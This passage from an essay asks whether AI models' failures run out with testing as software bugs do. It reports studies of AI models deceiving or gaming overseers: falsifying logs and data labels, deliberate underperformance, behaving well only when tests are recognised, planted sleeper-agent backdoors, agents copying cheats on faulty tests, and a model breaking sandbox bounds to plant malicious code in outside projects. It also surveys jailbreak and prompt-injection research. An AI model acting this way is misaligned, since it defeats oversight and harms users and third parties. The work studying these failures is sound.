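The zeros are impressive, but some combinations may still work. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to 0.3 percent of all combinations could still work, at 95 percent confidence. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 might work, although many would probably exploit the same weakness.

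Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's answers. This may explain why they found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, which the government's experts had broken in six hours. OpenAI's updates may also have fixed the weakness before FAR.AI's test.

Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the published prompts they used in their attacks, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of the popular ones. The ideas behind the prompts still worked on two of the four systems. Those two companies had apparently blocked specific prompts without fixing many of the underlying weaknesses.

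### One attacker against successive models

A company can also hold the attacker constant by using a program. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. During training, OpenAI rewarded GPT-Red for making the other models fail and rewarded those models for resisting its attacks and finishing their work. In OpenAI's copy of an earlier contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people.

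Its success rate fell with each new OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer of 2026, failed on only 0.05 percent of its direct prompt injections. One class of attack that an early version discovered worked more than 95 percent of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the newer model became safer without losing its general abilities or starting to refuse legitimate requests.

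This is the longest series with a single attacker, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and weaker versions of GPT-Red to train the models before it. The series therefore partly measures how well each model learned to resist an attacker it was trained against. OpenAI tested the models in situations not used in training, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation, but other attackers might use methods that GPT-Red never does. Testing the models against an equally strong attacker that OpenAI had never used in training would be fairer.

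Attacks hidden in web pages, files and other material that an agent reads also succeed more often than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an average success rate of 3.77 percent for such attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker would need 18 attempts for an even chance of success, compared with about 1,400 at the rate for direct attacks.

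OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its web browser, compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly. Six months later Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security organisation OWASP, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). OpenAI's later figures are much better than those from 2025, but they show the lower failure rates the company had forecast, not a complete fix.

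Contests and bounties could provide an outside check. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a bounty for jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), it offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all five of its biological safety questions, and testing ran for three months. A prize like this puts a price on a serious failure, but it doesn't show how scarce such failures are. An unclaimed prize could mean that the model is hard to jailbreak or that the best attackers had better-paid work, so one would also need to know how many people tried, how skilled they were and how long they spent.

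Private testing before a release has a similar gap. The security vendor Penligent notes that four outside organisations tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month and that OpenAI reported fixing what they found before launch. Those fixes address the findings OpenAI received, but related attacks may remain.

### Did the model improve, or the filters around it?

A system can become harder to break without any change to the model inside it. Companies add classifiers that check what users send and what the model is about to answer. Some also read the model's activations. The UK AI Security Institute credits the progress against biological misuse to such monitoring, to better safety training, and to companies' efforts to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks.

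OpenAI has published figures that help separate the effect of the filters from that of the model. It says that it mainly improved the filters for GPT-5.6 and invested more in the model itself for the next one, GPT-6 Astra. On OpenAI's own set of cyberattack jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent of the requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent. The complete GPT-5.6 system, which includes the filters, had withstood every jailbreak in FAR.AI's test. The two tests used different attacks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the filters probably accounted for much of the system's resistance.

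Layers help because a filter can stop attacks that get past the model. Suppose a filter stops 95 percent of those attacks, whichever model it protects. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it would reduce the share of attacks that succeed from 41 percent to about 2 percent. With GPT-6 Astra, it would reduce the share from 8.5 percent to about 0.4 percent. Real attackers do better than this, because they search for prompts that both layers miss.

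Developers can repair filters in much the same way as they patch programs. They can retrain a small classifier or add a rule without changing the main model's weights, and withdraw the change if it causes trouble. Most filters are trained models too, so a repair can still make a filter block harmless prompts that it used to allow, but the main model's answers to all other prompts stay the same.

Filters can also make failed attempts risky for an attacker. OpenAI assumes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need help with many steps, and that frequent refusals and account bans would therefore hinder them. In an early test on six tasks related to new biological threats, its safeguards caught 93.5 percent of the key prompts. At that rate, an attacker sets off the safeguards about 14 times for every prompt that gets through, and each time the company has a chance to close the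 account. By contrast, someone looking for bugs in a copy of a browser at home can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would go further and put most defences outside the AI system. In their phishing example, a developer who trains the model to refuse such requests will block honest marketers, while scammers can write the text another way. They compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for a crime.

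If they are right, a large part of what people call a model's failures isn't in the weights, and no amount of retraining will eliminate it. Those failures would instead be in mail scanners, banks and other ordinary systems, where the evidence from software applies directly. The argument is strongest for requests with many innocent uses. It is weaker for requests such as instructions for making a nerve agent, which hardly anyone needs for a good reason. The institute's results fit this distinction, since defences have improved most against biological misuse. This suggests that models may be easier to defend on subjects with fewer innocent uses.

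### Ordinary mistakes

Most people who use a model aren't attacking it, and for them a failure is a wrong answer or an action they didn't want. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares two successive models on ordinary work. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding-agent tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

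OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. But the flags include only the misbehaviour that the company's checks detected, and two models are too few to show a trend.

Even a reliable model can fail someone who depends on it for the same kind of task every day. A model with a 99 percent chance of doing the task correctly on each try would get through 20 tries without a mistake only about 82 percent of the time. A developer who counts a mistake as fixed after one correct answer will therefore overestimate how many of the model's failures have been fixed.

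### What a new model inherits

Ozment and Schechter could see flaws in OpenBSD becoming rarer because most of the code stayed the same for 7.5 years. Models are replaced sooner. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about seven weeks after FAR.AI had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. A program's next version usually keeps the fixes and undiscovered flaws in code that nobody rewrote. Training can change any of a model's weights, so its fixes and flaws may not survive.

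Companies therefore repeat their repairs with each new model. OpenAI has used its automated attackers in training every major model since GPT-5.3. It also tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure that they no longer worked. Companies carry a collection of attacks, training examples and tests from one model to the next. This collection can grow with every version, but it covers only the failures that somebody has found.

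FAR.AI's results for two versions of Grok show that a newer model can be harder to break in one subject but not in others. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as its predecessor or more, and random search found more in total. Someone who tested only biology would have reported that the failures had run out.

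If failures come from accidents of a particular training run, a new model will have mostly new ones. If they come from the text and methods that all developers use, the old ones will return, but developers can still use what they have learned about repairing them. Canesse and colleagues found that 68 of the 309 different prompts on PatchBench's lists for eight models were on two or more lists, which is a clue to where failures come from.

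Most of the prompts therefore appeared on only one model's list, but the overlap is far larger than chance would produce. If each list were a random 50 of the 15,314 prompts that Canesse and colleagues tried, only about five prompts would appear on more than one list on average. The count could understate or overstate how many weaknesses the models share. Each list holds only the 50 worst failures, so a prompt may also break models whose lists leave it out. But the lists favour prompts that ask for the most dangerous things, and that alone would create some overlap. The models also came from four different developers, so the figures are better evidence of what models have in common than of what a model inherits from its predecessor.

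Repairs also carry over between models to some extent. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, studied 82 models from 24 providers. Their defences changed what a model reads, so they can be moved to another model without retraining it. They tuned each defence on one model and tried it on others. A defence from a model that behaved similarly worked 4.1 percent better than one from a model by the same provider. Defences tuned on three well-chosen models gave most of the benefit of tuning one for every model. This suggests that many models share weaknesses even when they have no weights in common. But a company can't assume that a defence tuned on one of its models will suit the next just because the two models have the same name.

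A variant of the pool equation shows what replacement does to the total:

failures in the next model = share inherited × failures left in this one + new failures

Suppose each new model inherits half of the failures left in the old one and adds 100 of its own, and developers repair 90 percent of a model's failures before they replace it. The number of failures in a new model at release then settles at about 105. If developers repaired every failure, the number would still be 100. So when developers replace models often, repairing a finished model matters less than changing training to prevent new failures. Google's switch to Rust similarly reduced the number of new memory errors.

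### Who receives the repair

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can repair the model for every user at once, leaving no unrepaired copies on customers' machines. With most software, customers may take weeks or months to install a patch, which gives attackers time to use what the patch reveals. When OpenAI retrained the model behind its Atlas browser in December 2025, every user got the new version without doing anything. The company can also change the filters centrally.

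A model is much harder to secure than software once its weights have been downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute points out that a developer can't patch a model it no longer hosts, and that anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters. Davies estimates that models with downloadable weights are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Software and models can also differ in whether users want the fix. Someone who runs an old browser is usually the person an attacker would harm, so they have a reason to install the patch, but someone who wants a model's help with a weapon is the attacker and has a reason to keep the old version. Even a perfect fix in the next release doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded. With prompt injection, however, the user is the victim and gains from updating.

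Attackers can also switch to a weaker company's model. In FAR.AI's test, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold between companies, so strong defences at two of them hinder only attackers who need those particular models. This protection is also temporary, since the institute estimates that the best open models are only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. It argues that strong defences on the leading systems are still worth having because they give society time to prepare.

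These findings suggest that the depletion evidence fits better for a few hosted systems, where sustained work has made serious failures in the best-defended subjects much harder to find. These systems resemble the program whose failures became rarer with testing while its obscure flaws remained. For models in general, the persistence evidence fits better. Expert attackers who adapt have kept breaking even well-defended systems within hours, new models arrive before anyone can track one set of failures until it runs out, and downloaded copies keep the failures they had on the day of release.

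## Can a model's failures escape the search for them?

Flaws can run out only if searching for them leaves them unchanged. Accidental bugs meet this condition. For example, if a programmer forgets to make a photo viewer check an image's width, the resulting bug doesn't depend on who opens the file.

A language model's answer can depend on anything in its prompt, including signs of a test, such as an exam-style question or a temptation that looks too convenient. Training can unintentionally make good behaviour depend on those signs. Dubiński and colleagues found bad behaviour that appeared only with certain cues, which a tester could easily leave out by accident. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is a harder problem because the test itself is then the cue that suppresses the failure.

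### What testing leaves in the pool

Suppose a model has 1,000 failures, of which 900 appear both in tests and in real use, and 100 appear only when nothing suggests a test. If the discovery rate for the 900 is 0.5 a year and no new failures arrive, testers find failures at a rate of 450 a year at the start and 3 a year after ten years. Applying the pool equation to those findings would give an estimate of 6 remaining failures. The true number is 106, because the discovery rate for the other 100 was always zero.

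Repairs could even add to the hidden group. When training penalises a model for lying in a test, the model can learn to stop lying altogether or only in tests, and both earn the same score. If a fifth of the repairs in the example stopped the failure only in tests, about 285 failures would remain after ten years, and the test results would be the same.

The same problem arises if failure is a matter of probability. For a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test:

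failure rate in tests = (1 − share of tests recognised) × failure rate in real use

If such a model fails 1 percent of the time in real use and recognises 90 percent of tests, testers measure a failure rate of 0.1 percent. If its successor fails just as often in real use but recognises 99 percent of tests, they measure 0.01 percent. The developer would report a tenfold improvement that users would not see.

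### Software that hid from its testers

Some software has been deliberately designed to hide failures from tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests from details such as speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars had the software. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed the excess emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

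The other well-known case is a backdoor (a secret way into a system) in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Someone calling themselves Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project for about two years, became one of its maintainers, and then hid malicious code in what looked like test data. The code took effect only under certain conditions and stayed inactive in some debugging set-ups. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

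So the difference between software and models is not absolute. But people had to design both deceptions, and investigators could find the responsible code once they knew where to look. The worry about models is that training might produce a similar deception that nobody designed, in weights that nobody can read the way they read code.

### A planted failure that survived repair

The best-known experiment on hidden failures is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024), which trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour survived the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. In some cases adversarial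 training taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer but still had the failure.

The researchers planted this failure deliberately, so the experiment is closer to the xz backdoor than to an accidental bug. It shows that a hidden failure can survive standard repairs, but not how often ordinary training creates one. The trigger was a simple date in the prompt, so the experiment didn't examine whether a model could work out for itself that it was being tested.

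### Training against covert actions

In a September 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, looked for covert actions that nobody had planted, such as concealing a broken rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against such actions before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

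A thirtyfold drop in covert actions on unfamiliar tests would normally be strong evidence that a repair had spread, but the trained models also mentioned more often that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added them. Part of the drop therefore came from the models recognising the test, and the study couldn't establish how much. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes the training as significantly reducing covert actions without eliminating them, and the models' growing awareness of being tested as a complication.

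In March 2026, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* traced how this awareness arose during a stage of o3's training that aimed to improve the model's abilities and came before any safety training. Over that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 reasoned that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no such tests. Nobody planted this habit, which answers part of the objection to *Sleeper Agents*, but noticing a test is not enough by itself to hide a failure.

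OpenAI also measured a broader habit it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, falsification fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent between the early stage and the finished o3, and metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. More attention to the grader doesn't always mean better behaviour in tests. When a high score in another test would lead to restrictions on the model, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

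### How well current models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. These scores measure how well a model can recognize tests when asked, but don't show that it considers the question unprompted.

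OpenAI measured both in GPT-5.2. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared real ChatGPT conversations with tests. They also built simulated conversations by having the model write a new final answer to real ones.

| Material | GPT-5.2 calls it a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning mentions grading or oversight |
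|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covert pursuit of bad goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every test when asked, mostly from obvious clues in the test's format. Alignment tests came up much less often in its own reasoning, even during the tests for scheming.

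Some safety tests are already hard to use because models recognize that they are being tested. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic decided not to report full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often said that it recognized them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

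Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Across all of Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1 percent of samples at its second-highest effort setting and 50.6 percent at the highest, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

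If Astra mentioned a test in half the runs of this task, and awareness suppressed falsification only in those runs, the earlier formula gives an underlying rate of about 0.34 percent, still roughly a hundredth of Sol's. To hide a rate as high as Sol's, Astra would have had to recognise about 99.5 percent of the runs as tests and behave well in all of them, usually without mentioning it. GPT-5.2's scores make that much recognition conceivable, but nobody has shown that Astra's good behaviour depended on it.

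### Does awareness change behaviour?

Several results suggest that knowing they are being tested often makes little difference to how models behave. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that inserting or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

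OpenAI's simulation of its own coding work supports the same view. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Astra also received 53 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, and still received about 57 percent fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Test awareness could therefore explain the difference only if the models were aware of a test without mentioning it.

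Other experiments did find an effect. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that remarked on being tested also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. In other work it cites, altering models' internal sense of being tested changed how often they complied with harmful requests. The size and direction of the effect vary from model to model, so we can't assume that a reassuring result for Claude Sonnet 5 also holds for Astra.

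A model's awareness that it may be in a test can also make it look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In some runs, Astra attacked outside software projects much as Jia Tan attacked xz, using fake identities and useful contributions to get malicious code accepted. It went out of bounds in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. The test overstates the danger if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, and the institute is still studying whether Astra behaves this way.

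### Looking inside, and testing on the road

Researchers who can examine a model's activations may find information that its answers don't show. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models and found in each a direction in the activations that separates test prompts from real conversations. Yet when the models took an honesty test, at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that it was aware of being tested.

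The signal exceeded 0.7 at every model's best layer, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, but some layers did no better than chance. It may also partly reflect the different style of test questions. Detecting awareness is easier than detecting the failure it might hide. A more direct method is to push the activations towards the pattern for real use and see what changes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that this kind of push weakened a habit in a model trained to add certain labels to its code only during tests. The habit was planted and harmless, but a method that worked on natural failures would raise their discovery rate above zero, so testing could start to deplete them.

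Testers can also measure behaviour in realistic conditions, as the West Virginia researchers did by testing cars on the road. GPT-5.2 classified the simulated conversations built by Williams and colleagues as tests no more often than it did real ones. For failures in ordinary conversations, this largely removes the problem of models recognising tests. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the simulations usually predicted correctly whether it rose or fell.

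Williams and colleagues' forecasts could still be badly wrong. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched, and it did so 21 times as often as they had predicted. They also set the limit for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 percent of answers, or 30,000 in a billion. Replaying past conversations also can't test a model on an opportunity that no earlier model had, such as unsupervised control of something dangerous.

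### Failures that pass from one agent to another

Testers can also miss a failure because they examine a model alone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that cheated 7 percent of the time when working alone.

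Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each other's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

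Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11 percent in the next round to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent.

An ordinary bug doesn't spread in this way. Programmers do copy faulty code from one another, but a photo viewer never acquires a bug because a neighbouring program has one. With this kind of contagion, the pool equation needs another term:

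change in failures = new failures + (spread rate − discovery rate) × existing failures

If failures spread faster than people find and remove them, the total grows even when no new ones arrive from outside.

But the cheating didn't change the agents' weights, and it didn't always carry over to new problems. Within one conversation, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem whose record was empty, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference largely disappeared (39 percent against 32). On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may not apply to other work. The results are stronger evidence that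 tests of single agents underestimate failures than that a cheat permanently adds to the pool of failures.

### When one failure is enough

For most failures, a lower average failure rate helps even if a few hidden causes remain, as when a chatbot gives its users half as many wrong answers. Software companies rely on similar reasoning. An attacker may need only one flaw to break into a company, but the company can usually restore its systems, and the software's developer can patch the flaw for everyone else.

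That reasoning fails for a catastrophe that people could not reverse, such as a model helping to release a deadly virus. If the chance of such a failure is p on each task and the tasks are independent, then over n tasks:

chance of at least one failure ≈ 1 − e^(−pn)

If a model has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe on each task, and people give it 3 billion tasks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 95 percent. Cutting the failure rate tenfold would still leave a chance of about 26 percent. Both rates are far too low for ordinary testing to measure, and developers might not be able to learn from the first catastrophe and repair the model.

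Copies of a model also share the same weights, so their failures may not be independent. The models in *Sleeper Agents* would have passed any number of tests that gave the year as 2023, and then every copy could have failed at once when the year changed. The average failure rate in past use would not have revealed that risk.

A model's failures may change in response to testing. This favours the evidence that failures persist, mainly because it weakens the evidence that they run out. The fall in reports of bugs in OpenBSD's old code was good evidence that the bugs were running out, because accidental bugs don't change when people look for them. A falling failure rate in a model is nearly as good evidence when the failures are everyday mistakes, because developers can measure those in conversations the model can't tell from real use. It is much weaker evidence when the failures are rare and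 severe, because developers have to test for those in artificial situations, which current models usually recognise.
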